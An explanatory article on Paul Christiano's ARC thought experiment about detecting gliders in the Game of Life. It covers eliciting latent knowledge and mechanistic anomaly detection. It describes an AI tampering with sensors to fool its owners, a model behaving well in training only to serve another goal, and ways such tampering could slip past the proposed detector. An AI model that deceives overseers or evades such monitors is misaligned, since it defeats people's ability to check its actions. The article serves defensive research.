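# Paul Christiano's "Finding gliders in the game of life" and its method for detecting causes inside a model

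## The problem the post addresses and its Game of Life setting

*Finding gliders in the game of life* is a thought experiment about how to find out what a predictive model represents. Paul Christiano published it on 1 December 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces him as the head of ARC and a former leader of alignment work at OpenAI.

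A model that has learned to predict data may contain parts that stand for objects in the world, even though nobody labelled those objects during training and the model never outputs them. Christiano calls this latent structure. To locate it, he proposes picking a correlation in the model's output, searching for the reason the model produces it, and using that reason to identify the object. In his thought experiment, two sensors in Conway's Game of Life, a very simple simulated world, are correlated because of small travelling patterns called gliders. The scientists in the thought experiment want to tell whether a glider or something else produced a particular pair of sensor readings.

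Christiano uses gliders as a stand-in for safe and happy humans. His aim is to distinguish observations of people who are safe from observations in which they only appear safe, and he admits that nobody has a practical need for a glider detector. He chose the Game of Life because its physics is much simpler than ours. The post reports no experiment, and its numbers are rough illustrations.

### The diamond in the vault

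The post addresses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it represents about the world when the observations it predicts could be misleading. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate unaided, so an AI runs them. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highly.

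The camera may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there, or because somebody has swapped in a fake or interfered with the camera. Making the measurements look good without achieving what they are supposed to measure is called sensor tampering. A search that scores plans by their footage does not rule out tampering, and some of the plans it finds will be too complicated for a person to follow. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera. They also thought it unwise to live with an AI that keeps searching for ways to fool its owners while the owners keep adding cameras.

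If the predictor correctly predicts that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond, the doctoring must be part of its calculation. This gives some hope that one could train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. It would be trained on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample to this plan. Training might produce a reporter that translates the predictor's model of events into human terms, but it might just as well produce one that answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. As long as people answer the training questions correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so their training scores don't favor either one. Their answers differ when the tampering is too good for a person to notice, because the reporter that imitates people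 then answers that the diamond is safe.

If good answers in training cannot settle the matter, one can look instead at how the model produces its output. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a companion piece that the glider post builds on, develops this idea with the same diamond example. It starts from situations in which the diamond looks safe and is safe. The model's predictions there are very specific, in that millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and it stays the same from one moment to the next. Something about the model's weights and inputs must explain this. If the model contains a detailed physics simulation, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

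Now suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The predicted footage does not change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The picture is steady because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. ARC's strategy for ELK is therefore to find the normal reason for a regularity on data free of tampering, and then to test whether that reason still applies in a new case. ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which means flagging cases in which a model's output arises by a different internal mechanism from the usual one. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for odd inputs, whereas MAD would flag an input only if the model handled it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself was odd.

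The glider post works through this strategy on a case small enough to write out. ARC evidently regarded the two pieces as a pair, since a later post, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, sends readers to both of them for an overview of the general plan. That plan has three parts according to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*: making the notion of an explanation precise, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a given instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation. Most of the glider post is about the checking. (MAD still appears in ARC's account of its research from June 2026, as an optional ingredient.)

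### Life, gliders and two sensors

The Game of Life runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Time moves in steps, and at every step all cells update at once according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. With fewer or more, it dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

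There is nothing else to the physics of this world, and no randomness after the starting position. A glider is a group of five live cells that these rules carry across empty space. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
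# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

A glider is a shape that keeps reappearing in a new place as cells switch on and off; the cells themselves don't move. The LifeWiki article *Glider* credits Richard Guy with spotting it in 1969, when Conway's group was tracking another pattern by hand and he called out that a piece was walking. Gliders often emerge from random starting positions, so they can appear in Christiano's story even though nobody puts them there on purpose.

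The scientists in the story cannot see the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, each of which reports at every timestep whether a particular cell is alive. Christiano places the sensors 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider takes four steps to move one cell diagonally, so it causes the same readings at B exactly 100 steps after it causes them at A. The sensors are outside the grid's physics and read their cells without disturbing them. One could instead build them from live cells, as real cameras are built from atoms, but he thinks this would add a lot of complexity without changing the analysis.

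What the scientists get from each run is two strings of bits. They notice that B often reports a live cell 100 timesteps after A does, and they call this an A-B pattern. Christiano supposes that each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors had nothing to do with each other, A-B patterns would occur at a rate of

0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps,

but in fact they occur on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. Put differently, when A fires, B fires 100 steps later about one time in ten, where chance would make it one time in a thousand. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and name it a "glider". They have no idea that it consists of five live cells.

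The same figures show why a detector would be useful. If coincidence keeps producing A-B patterns at roughly the rate independence predicts, then about one pattern in a hundred is a coincidence, and no one can tell which from the sensor readings alone.

### The model and the kind of explanation it needs

To make sense of their world, the scientists collect many sensor readings and train a generative model on them. The model is a function that turns random bits into sequences of readings like the ones they observed. It makes good predictions and, in particular, reproduces the surprisingly high rate of A-B patterns. The scientists conclude that something inside the model must correspond to gliders.

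Christiano then stipulates that the model is a Life simulator. It uses its random bits to fill a large grid, with 10% of cells alive and 90% dead, runs the rules of Life for 1,000 timesteps, and outputs the 1,000 bits that each sensor would report.

This is a generous assumption, because two strings of bits provide little evidence about the physics of a whole grid. When ARC sketched a similar two-sensor task as a real training experiment, it expected the model would probably need extra prediction targets, such as the actual state of the grid, to learn the dynamics at all. The assumption also makes the search for latent structure much easier to describe, since the model has a cell for every cell in the world and a glider looks exactly the same in both. But the thought experiment is about what one could do with an explanation of a good model, so it is reasonable to start with a model whose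 workings are easy to see.

What would count as an explanation of the A-B patterns? A proof would be ideal, but proving anything about the average behaviour of a large random grid over 1,000 steps looks hopeless. ARC wants something weaker, which it had described the month before. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, began from a habit that is common in informal mathematics. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how they are related, we treat them as unrelated and multiply:

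P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The presumption of independence treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic argument is a step-by-step estimate, short of a proof, that relies on this presumption and can be revised when someone points out a new connection.

Prime numbers are a good example. A whole number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat neighbouring numbers x and x + 1 as independent, we estimate that both are prime in N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,200 pairs when N is one million. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The arithmetic behind the first estimate was correct, and the estimate was a reasonable guess for anyone who hadn't noticed this connection between neighbours.

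Christiano and colleagues distinguish heuristic arguments from running simulations and counting. Counting can show that A-B patterns are common in the model's output, but the scientists already know that. A heuristic argument has to estimate the rate from how the model works. The naive argument treats the two sensors as independent and predicts a rate of 0.0001%. The actual rate is 0.01%, which suggests that the argument has missed a connection. An explanation of the A-B patterns, in ARC's sense, is whatever one has to add to the argument to raise the estimate.

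ARC did not have a finished theory of such arguments when Christiano wrote the glider post. The November paper sets the goal of finding a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It lists six properties that a sensible estimator should have, such as leaving its guess unchanged when given an irrelevant argument. ARC knew of no estimator with all six. The glider post instead uses arguments simple enough for readers to judge for themselves.

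### What the scientists know

Christiano's estimates start from the rules of Life, for instance when he works out how likely a cell is to be alive after one step, but the scientists in his set-up do not know those rules. In the comments on the Alignment Forum, Ramana Kumar asked whether the scientists ever have to learn the rules, or whether the arguments they find can remain entirely opaque to them.

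Christiano replied that the scientists know how their model works, even though they start out not knowing how their world works. A heuristic argument is about the model, so they know enough to state one and check it. They don't have to follow the argument, although they could inspect the model and trace the steps. He compared them to researchers who evaluate arguments about how activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes) evolve, without any informal picture of what those activations correspond to in the world.

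This distinction is a little hard to keep in mind in the Life example, because the model is a copy of the world, and anyone who reads its code has read the rules of Life. The scientists just don't know that these are the rules of the world outside. The gap is much wider with a neural network, where people can inspect every weight and still may not be able to tell which part of the computation is about diamonds.

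Christiano mentions in passing that the scientists may have noticed more A-B patterns when there are fewer live cells around A and B. Kumar also asked how they could notice this if they never see a cell. Christiano conceded that this was confusing shorthand. The scientists would notice that the correlation between A and B is stronger when both sensors are otherwise fairly quiet and, if they had more sensors, when those were quiet as well. He expects them to use regularities like this to form a notion of which sensors are near each other and how active a region is. They could not connect "active" with live cells directly, but they could look inside the model for a heuristic argument that explains the same regularities, as they do for the A-B patterns.

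## Explaining the sensor pattern and testing a new case against the explanation

Christiano starts his explanation with an argument so crude that it implies sensors A and B are unrelated, then adds the mechanism that connects them.

### Treating every cell as independent

The crude argument estimates how many cells are alive at each step, on the assumption that every cell is independent of its neighbours. Let p be the share of live cells at some step. By the rules of Life, a cell is alive at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or two if it is already alive. There are 56 ways to pick three neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to pick two, so

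next density = 56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

From a starting density of 10%, the formula gives about 4.8% after one step, 0.7% after two and 0.003% after three. For small p the formula is close to 84p³, so each further step roughly cubes the density. After four steps the estimate is about two live cells in a trillion.

Only the first of these figures is exact, because only the starting cells are independent. Adjacent cells share several neighbours, so cells tend to come alive next to each other, and a clump can survive where scattered cells would die. Some clumps don't change until something hits them. A 2×2 square is one example, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Debris of this kind is called ash.

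Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, derived the same formula and compared it with simulations. The formula predicts that the density falls to zero if it is below 19% and settles at 37% if it is above. Real grids end up with about 3% of cells alive. The error comes from ignoring which cells are next to each other, because the simulations matched the formula when Reia and Kinouchi gave each cell eight randomly chosen neighbours at every step.

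Christiano knows about these errors and leaves them in, since a better estimate of the density would not explain the A-B patterns. If all cells are independent, so are the two cells under the sensors, and the estimated rate of A-B patterns stays at the 0.0001% expected by chance. Allowing for ash doesn't change this, because a square of debris on sensor A will keep A firing but has no effect on a cell 25 diagonal steps away.

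(The 3% figure also shows how loosely the numbers in the story fit the actual Game of Life. Each sensor reads one cell, so on a real grid it would be on about 3% of the time or more, not 0.1%.)

### Adding the glider

To explain the correlation, Christiano describes a series of events that leads to an A-B pattern:

- The starting position happens to contain the five live cells of a glider. He puts the probability at about 0.004% per cell.
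- The cells in the glider's path are empty. The crude argument makes this fairly likely, since it predicts an almost empty grid.
- If the glider is on the diagonal through A and B, it passes A and then, 100 steps later, B. This step needs no estimate, because one can simply run the rules.

The post does not derive the 0.004%, but it probably comes from the four shapes that a glider heading in a given direction cycles through. Each shape has five live cells. The chance that five particular cells all start alive is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so the total for four shapes is about 0.004%.

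If this reconstruction is right, the estimate ignores the cells that have to be dead. A glider's five live cells fit in a 3×3 square, which leaves four dead cells inside the square and a ring of 16 around it. The chance that all 20 start dead is 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and including it would lower the estimate to about 0.0005%.

Christiano then concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004% of timesteps. He does not show how a rate per cell becomes a rate per timestep. The two are related because gliders move at a constant speed, so a glider in a given position over sensor A at a given time must have started from one particular place. Strictly, any of the glider's five live cells could be the one that A reads, so the rate should be five times higher, or 0.02%. This correction and the one for dead cells have opposite effects, and neither matters much because the figure is only an illustration.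 Christiano points out two other errors. Gliders can form after the start, which makes 0.004% too low, and there is more ash in the way than the crude argument predicts, which makes the estimated chance of a clear path too high.

Taken at face value, the 0.004% estimate is 40 times the rate under independence and 40% of the observed rate of 0.01%. Christiano calls this a massive increase but says the estimate is "still not very good" and thinks a bit of work would improve it. The argument now includes a reason for the two sensors to fire together, which is all he needs for the next step.

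### Checking a new case

The scientists want to use this explanation to tell whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern. The explanation is short enough that they could read it, realise that a "glider" is a certain arrangement of five cells, and look for that arrangement. Christiano instead wants a precise test that a computer could run on its own, because reading the explanation relies heavily on human understanding, and people may not be able to understand an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters.

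The explanation has the form "often X and Y happen, and this leads to an A-B pattern", where X is that the five cells of a glider appear and Y is that nothing gets in the way. To classify a new A-B pattern, the method checks whether X and Y both happened. If they did, the explanation captures the case and the pattern is attributed to a glider. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. Suppose a glider passes A and crashes, and flickering debris happens to switch on the cell at B at the right moment. X is true but Y is false, so the test correctly rules out a glider as the cause, even though the sensor readings are the same as if the glider had reached B.

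The test is easy because the argument is a short list of events and the model records every cell, so one can check whether each event occurred. Heuristic arguments in general may not be lists of events. A step might estimate an average, or state that two quantities tend to rise together. Such a step describes many runs of the model, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to hold in a single run. One would have to ask how much of a given instance the argument captures, and Christiano was not sure that this question always has an answer. He was tentatively optimistic, but warned that having to answer it might become a major extra requirement for a theory of heuristic arguments.

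Christiano did think it had an answer for cumulant propagation, a method he and colleagues had described in an appendix to their November 2022 paper. The method passes a statistical summary of the inputs (averages, correlations between pairs, and interactions within larger groups) through a computation one operation at a time, and sets any interaction it does not track to zero. The 2022 version could produce absurd results, such as a negative estimate for the average of a square. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used a refined version to estimate the average output of wide neural networks with random weights. It beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

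That result concerns averages over many inputs, whereas the glider test requires judging a single input. There has been much less progress on single inputs. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn the idea of a model doing well "for the wrong reasons" on a particular input into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### When there are several reasons

A better argument than Christiano's would probably include several ways for an A-B pattern to arise. He gives three as an illustration:

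| Reason for the A-B pattern | Share of timesteps |
|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% |
| A and B both fire by coincidence | 0.0001% |
| An acorn appears between A and B and spreads to both | 0.000001% |

An acorn is a small pattern that keeps growing for a long time. Christiano is not certain that an acorn can produce an A-B pattern, but he uses it because the true next item on the list would be harder to describe.

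At this point, the explanation captures new cases that are coincidences or acorns as well as those that are gliders. The scientists can exclude the coincidences by asking only for an explanation of why A-B patterns are more common than chance. Coincidences make up about 2.4% of the patterns in the table, but that explanation can leave them out because they are what two unrelated sensors would produce and so contribute nothing to the correlation.

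Acorns do contribute slightly to the correlation. So would a machine built to convince the scientists that a glider is present, which is the Game of Life's version of sensor tampering. Christiano notes that such machines are possible, at least if the sensors are part of the grid. However precisely the scientists describe what gliders do, they probably can't rule out every such alternative, so he supposes that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%. In practice, the scientists have a long series of deductions about a model, with nothing labeled "glider" or "acorn".

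The scientists can insist that gliders are the main cause in the training data. They can require any candidate for "the glider explanation" to account for at least some threshold share of the correlation, say 99.9%. Christiano's simple argument predicts only 40% of the observed rate, so meeting the threshold would take a much more complete explanation. Many candidates may pass, including one that covers both gliders and acorns, so the scientists still need a way to choose among them.

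ARC's original idea was to take the simplest argument that explains most of the correlation. Mentioning acorns makes an argument longer but explains almost nothing more, so the simplest argument might leave them out. ARC still thinks this works better than other ways of steering a reporter towards honest answers, but does not expect it to work every time. It would fail, for instance, if a general statement covering both gliders and acorns were shorter than one about gliders alone.

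The approach that ARC adopted instead does not choose at all. It considers every argument that meets the threshold, and flags a new case as possibly not a glider if any one of them fails to capture it. ARC's companion post on anomaly detection spells out the rule. Suppose an explanation consists of N separate mechanisms which produce the behaviour with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. A sub-explanation keeps some of these mechanisms and drops the rest. It counts as "plausibly good" if the probabilities of the mechanisms it keeps add up to at least

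(1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N),

where ε is a small number that should be larger than the share of the behaviour that tampering and other bad mechanisms cause in the training data. With a threshold of 99.9%, ε is 0.1%.

Suppose an acorn causes an A-B pattern. If we drop the acorn mechanism from the explanation, the remaining glider mechanism still accounts for 99.99% of the correlation, which is above the threshold. But it does not capture the new case, since no glider travelled from A to B, so the case is flagged. If an ordinary glider causes the pattern, we would have to drop the glider mechanism to avoid capturing the case, and the rest of the explanation accounts for only 0.01% of the correlation. Every sub-explanation that meets the threshold must therefore include the glider mechanism, so the case passes. The method does not require anyone to know which mechanism is which.

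The rule can also flag legitimate cases that depend on a rare mechanism. Suppose one kind of collision between bits of debris regularly produces gliders, these gliders account for 0.05% of the correlation, and the explanation lists them as a separate mechanism. When one of them travels from A to B, we can drop its mechanism and still explain 99.95% of the correlation, so the rule flags a real glider. Lowering ε to 0.02% would fix this example, because the acorn mechanism, at 0.01%, would still be small enough to drop and the collision mechanism would not. But this works only because acorns are rarer than the collisions. If the rarest legitimate mechanism is less common in the training data than the tampering, any ε that flags the tampering also flags the legitimate mechanism.

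In ARC's more extreme example, a billion equally important mechanisms keep the image of the diamond in the vault stable, and ε is one in a billion. A case that depends on any single mechanism then looks the same as tampering. ARC suggests making ε small enough to avoid this, or asking the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons for success appear about as often as usual. It considers these false alarms mild and manageable, which seems fair as long as the training data are clean enough to allow a very small ε. ARC is more worried about cases in which something good happens in a way that is rare in the training data, such as a glider that comes from a glider gun.

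### Splitting the argument on an irrelevant fact

The rule depends heavily on what counts as a separate mechanism. Gliders and acorns are natural parts of an explanation, but Christiano shows that dividing an argument artificially would ruin the detector.

Take any fact F about a run, such as that certain cells far from the sensors are alive at the start. The argument "sometimes a glider appears and travels from A to B" can be split into two:

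- Sometimes F is true, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.
- Sometimes F is false, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.

Suppose a new case contains an ordinary glider, and pick four distant cells that happened to start alive in that run, which a large grid will always have. Let F be the fact that all four start alive. Each cell has a 10% chance of starting alive, so F is true in only 0.01% of runs. The sub-argument for runs in which F is false therefore explains 99.99% of the correlation, well above the threshold, but does not capture the new case, so the rule flags it. The same construction works on every new case, with a different choice of cells each time, so the rule flags everything and is useless as a detector.

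The sub-argument is logically valid. One can prove that an outcome is common by proving that some condition usually holds and that the outcome is common when it does, even if the second proof never uses the condition. In its companion post, ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation should instead be like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad.

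Preferring simple arguments might help exclude such splits, since the condition on the four cells makes the argument longer without explaining anything. ARC chose not to pursue this and hoped to exclude them through the structure of the arguments instead. Christiano suggests two ways to do this and considers both plausible.

One option is to change what it means to capture a case. The reasoning about the glider never uses the assumption that F is false, so it also holds in the new case, where F is true, and one could decide that the argument captures that case too. This approach would require heuristic arguments that make clear which assumptions each step really uses. It would also have to handle arguments that use an assumption trivially, just so that it counts as used.

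The other option is to find a single argument that explains the training data and search only its parts, instead of considering every argument that explains the data. If the original argument does not mention the four distant cells, an argument that begins "probably these four cells are not all alive" is not part of it. The companion post's definition of a sub-explanation already works this way. The meaning of "part" is fairly clear for cumulant propagation, because in the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, an argument is a list of interactions to track and a part is a shorter list. For other kinds of heuristic argument, somebody would still have to define what counts as a part.

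Restricting the search also makes the method depend heavily on the argument one starts with. In the worst case, that argument might go through the training runs one by one, with a separate part for each run and nothing that applies to a new one. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with proofs that check every possible input. They accept such a proof as an explanation but consider it a bad one, because each of its many steps seems to work out by coincidence. They suggest scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the behaviour, with a penalty for length, but they consider the exact formula unreasonable and had not found a better one. ARC would need some measure of this kind to be confident that its starting argument has parts like "glider" and "acorn" rather than parts like "run 33,004".

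## Gliders with unusual origins, real strawberries, and readers' reactions

### Gliders from a gun

A glider gun is a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps emitting gliders. If one happens to form and points along the diagonal through A and B, each glider produces an A-B pattern. Most people would say gliders caused these patterns, but Christiano's test would probably flag them all. The explanation behind the test includes gliders normally forming from five live cells in the random starting position, and a glider from a gun did not form that way.

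Lowering ε, the small share of the correlation that an explanation may leave out, could make the explanation cover gliders produced by a rare kind of collision, but not gliders produced by guns. The best-known gun, which Bill Gosper found in 1970, has 36 live cells, and the chance that 36 particular cells all start alive on the model's grid is 0.1³⁶. If no gun forms in the training data, guns explain none of the correlation there, so an explanation can leave them out however small ε is.

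ARC thinks it is reasonable to flag a glider gun as an anomaly, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. They could add examples with guns to the training data and accept only explanations that also capture those examples. This would require correct labels, and Christiano worries that guns might appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people doing the labelling.

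The diamond in the vault shows why this matters for ELK. In ARC's companion post, the diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because a thief takes it and tampers with the sensors. If the training data contain no robberies, an anomaly detector will flag the tampering, but it may flag the clever defence just as readily. The owner wants an AI partly because it might find a defence nobody has tried. An anomaly detector alone is therefore not enough, because a solution to ELK has to distinguish such a defence from a deception.

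ARC still thinks an anomaly detector would be useful. With one, an AI could protect the diamond in ways that no human understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the usual mechanism. Flagging anomalies might also be enough to handle a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, since people could step in whenever its behaviour had an unusual cause.

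### The latest common cause

Christiano's proposed fix relies on two sensors. A gun or the random starting position produces a glider, which travels to A and then to B. He wants to identify the "latest" common cause, meaning the last event in this chain that leads to both sensor readings. That event is a glider passing A with a clear path to B, whether or not the glider came from a gun. ARC does not think the problem is fixable with only one sensor, because nothing would distinguish the glider from the events that led up to it. In practice the scientists would have many other regularities to use, but Christiano thinks two sensors capture the main idea.

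Under the original rule, an explanation only had to account for enough of the correlation in the training data. The new rule requires it to account for:

- the A-B correlation in the training data, up to the threshold
- sensor A firing in the new case
- sensor B firing in the new case

The method then searches for an explanation that does all of this but does not capture the A-B correlation in the new case. If it finds one, it flags the case as possibly not a glider.

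An explanation of the training data has to include something like "if a glider passes A and meets no debris, an A-B pattern follows". To also explain why B fires when the glider comes from a gun, it has to establish that a glider did pass A and met no debris, so it can no longer leave out the gun. These two statements together imply the A-B pattern, so Christiano hopes that no explanation can miss it and that the case therefore passes.

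Suppose that one glider crosses A and a different glider crosses B from the side 100 steps later. An explanation can take the usual account of the training data and add that one glider hit A and another hit B. This accounts for both readings without connecting them, so the rule flags the case. An acorn might fail in the same way if an explanation can state separately that it reached A and that it reached B.

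The companion post applies the same idea to a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and a little algebra makes the step clearer. Let D be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if a thief has tampered with both sensors. If tampering is rare and we treat it as unrelated to D, each sensor's reading is roughly D + T. The covariance of the readings, which measures how much they vary together, is then

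Cov(camera, plate) ≈ Var(D) + Var(T),

where Var measures how much a quantity varies from case to case. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of training cases and tampering occurs in one case in a million. Var(D) is then 0.09 and Var(T) is about 0.000001, so an explanation can drop the Var(T) term and still account for more than 99.99% of the covariance. It can keep the separate facts that tampering makes the camera look good and that tampering makes the plate look good. This accounts for each reading in a tampering case but not for their agreement, so the rule flags the case.

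No explanation can drop Var(D), however. When a clever defence saves the diamond, the explanation has to include the defence to account for either reading, and the defence affects the sensors only by keeping the diamond safe. The Var(D) term therefore covers the new case and it passes. (This version needs some training cases in which the diamond visibly goes missing. If it were always safe, Var(D) would be zero and there would be no correlation to explain.)

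Like the original rule, the repair is vulnerable to artificial splits. Someone could split the statement about gliders passing A into one about gliders from the starting position and another about gliders from guns. The statement about the starting position explains the training correlation on its own. An explanation could add, as separate facts, that a gun's glider crossed A and that it arrived at B, without connecting the two readings. The repaired rule would then flag the gun again.

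Christiano points out a more basic gap, which is that it is unclear what a correlation in a single case even means. A correlation is a fact about many cases. In any one case, A fired and B fired 100 steps later, whether one glider was responsible or two. We could calculate how much the case adds to the overall correlation by multiplying the amounts by which the two readings exceed their averages:

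(1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.998.

But this number is also the same for one glider and for two. The method needs a way to decide how much of the 0.998 a particular explanation accounts for.

As with the original test, Christiano is confident of this only for cumulant propagation. In a comment under ARC's companion post, he said that cumulant propagation and Wick products had given ARC a clearer idea of how to attribute an effect to part of an argument. (A Wick product is a product of random quantities with the contribution of their averages and correlations subtracted.)

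Christiano wrote that ARC's notion of a heuristic argument was too informal to evaluate the repair concretely, and that "we're just not sure if it will work". ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations and attribution would work. In 2026, ARC's Michael Winer described mechanistic anomaly detection as a whole as mostly on hold, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic about it.

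### What would count as a glider

If everything worked as he hoped, Christiano would expect these verdicts:

| What happens | A glider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One glider passes A and a second glider passes B | No | An explanation can account for each reading separately |
| A glider passes A and hits debris, and a new glider forms nearby and heads for B | No | The glider that passed A is not the one that reached B |
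| A glider starts to fall apart after hitting debris, then hits more debris and recovers | Probably not | An explanation can drop this kind of crash and still meet the threshold, unless such crashes are common |
| A gun or another unusual mechanism makes the glider | Hopefully | The glider travels from A to B as usual, but the verdict depends on the repair |
| Special machinery clears debris out of the glider's way | Hopefully | The glider still travels from A to B, but the verdict depends on the repair and on how the scientists specify gliders |

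The sensors report an A-B pattern in every row. The glider that recovers from a crash is an awkward case, because many people would call it the same glider throughout. Christiano expects an explanation to list this kind of crash separately from "the glider meets no debris", so how the method classifies it depends on how much of the training correlation it accounts for. One particular lucky crash would probably account for too little, but the classification could change if there were a systematic reason why gliders survive many different crashes with their travel time unchanged.

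The machinery that clears the glider's path looks like a harder case than the gun, because the gun acts before the glider reaches A, while the machinery operates between A and B, the stretch that the explanation is supposed to describe. Christiano suggests that the exact delay might help. If the scientists identify glider travel as the reason B fires exactly 100 steps after A, the machinery matters less, because the glider's speed still sets the delay even if the glider needed help to survive.

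### A strawberry on a plate

Christiano then turns to the problem of getting a very smart AI to put a strawberry on a plate, an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, often uses. If ARC's approach to ELK succeeded, people should be able to check whether a proposed action leads to a real strawberry on the plate. The check should work even if the action were a complicated military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth, and even if an equally complicated action could produce a fake that no human could tell from a real one.

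(Yudkowsky's more recent version asks for two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells but not of molecules. Christiano thinks his approach could define this too, but finds it more complicated and less interesting.)

The correlation here is between observations of strawberries, such as their shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. Christiano imagines an AI with a detailed model of physics and a probability distribution over how the world starts out. To describe the world well, this distribution has to include supermarkets containing objects with all of these properties. Objects tend to keep their properties over time, and the properties produce the observations, as when light reflecting off the pigment looks red. The distribution also includes seeds whose genes are correlated in the same way and which grow into more strawberries.

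He then applies the same rule as for gliders, with the threshold raised to 99.9999%.

Suppose a laboratory in New Jersey makes an imitation strawberry that looks and tastes exactly right. The method does not count it as a strawberry, because an explanation can meet the threshold without mentioning that people sometimes make imitations. This requires observations strict enough that almost no fakes in the training data pass, since at this threshold fakes can account for at most one millionth of the correlation.

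Christiano does not count an atom-for-atom replica as a real strawberry either. Its pigment and sugar produce its colour and flavour in the normal way, but they occur together because a machine copied them both, and one can imagine the machine copying only some parts of the strawberry. He also rejects a berry from a plant that somebody grew after sequencing a strawberry's genome and synthesising an identical one. The genes produce the fruit by the normal biological process, but they occur together because of the sequencing and synthesis.

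A strawberry that a robot picks in a field counts as real. Its properties occur together for the usual reason, and any explanation that reaches 99.9999% must cover how strawberries keep their properties when moved. But if no robot has picked a strawberry before, the usual account of how a strawberry gets in front of a camera, in which people pick and deliver it, may not apply. Whether the strawberry counts then depends on the same kind of repair as in the glider gun case.

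If the robot's strawberry is smashed on the way and someone carefully rebuilds it, Christiano says it doesn't count as a real strawberry, because its properties were preserved by the rebuilding, whereas the usual explanation is that nothing disturbed them. He adds that this depends on what one means by a strawberry. Ideally, the rebuilt strawberry would count exactly when the smashed one would have.

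These verdicts differ from the one on glider guns, where a glider with an unusual origin still counts, because the observations are connected differently. A glider that passes A goes on to cause the reading at B, so any explanation of B's reading must include the event that also explains A's. A strawberry's red colour does not cause its sweetness, so we can explain a replica's colour by the machine copying the pigment and, separately, its sweetness by the machine copying the sugar. The latest common cause of redness and sweetness is therefore further back, in the ancestry that strawberries share, and neither the replica nor the regrown berry gets its combination of properties from there in the usual way.

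The result therefore depends heavily on which correlation the scientists start from. If they started from the agreement between two cameras that both record something red and berry-shaped, the latest common cause would be the object in front of the cameras, and a replica would presumably pass.

### Replacing a person with a copy

Christiano first thought it was a bug that an atomic replica would not count, but later became convinced that this was the right behaviour. He compares it to asking an AI to move him from one place to another. He would not want the AI to kill him and create a perfect copy at the destination, even if it thought his atoms were constantly changing and had no fixed identity anyway. Under his approach, the AI would not treat this as an acceptable way to move him.

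Christiano also changed his mind about what the method should look for. The target is now whatever in the model gives rise to the correlation, and he no longer considers "a particular configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry" a plausible candidate. In a simple model, the source of the correlation might be a basic object called "strawberry". In a detailed one, it might be the shared evolutionary history of strawberries. A perfect atomic copy preserves neither. The companion post treats the diamond in the same way. If a robber swaps it for a perfect replica, the atoms in the vault are arranged as before. But that arrangement usually persists because atoms in a diamond stay in place under small disturbances, and the swap was a very large disturbance.

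One commenter asked why the copy would be unacceptable, saying they would accept it themselves because they consider a person to be their information system. This is a disagreement about personal identity, not about how the method works, since someone with this view could agree that the method rejects the copy but think it shouldn't. They might be able to make the method accept copies by including some among the accepted training examples, as the scientists could do with glider guns if they had the labels. Until people agree on this, rejecting copies seems the safer default, because a person who wanted to be copied can still say so afterwards.

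### Readers' reactions

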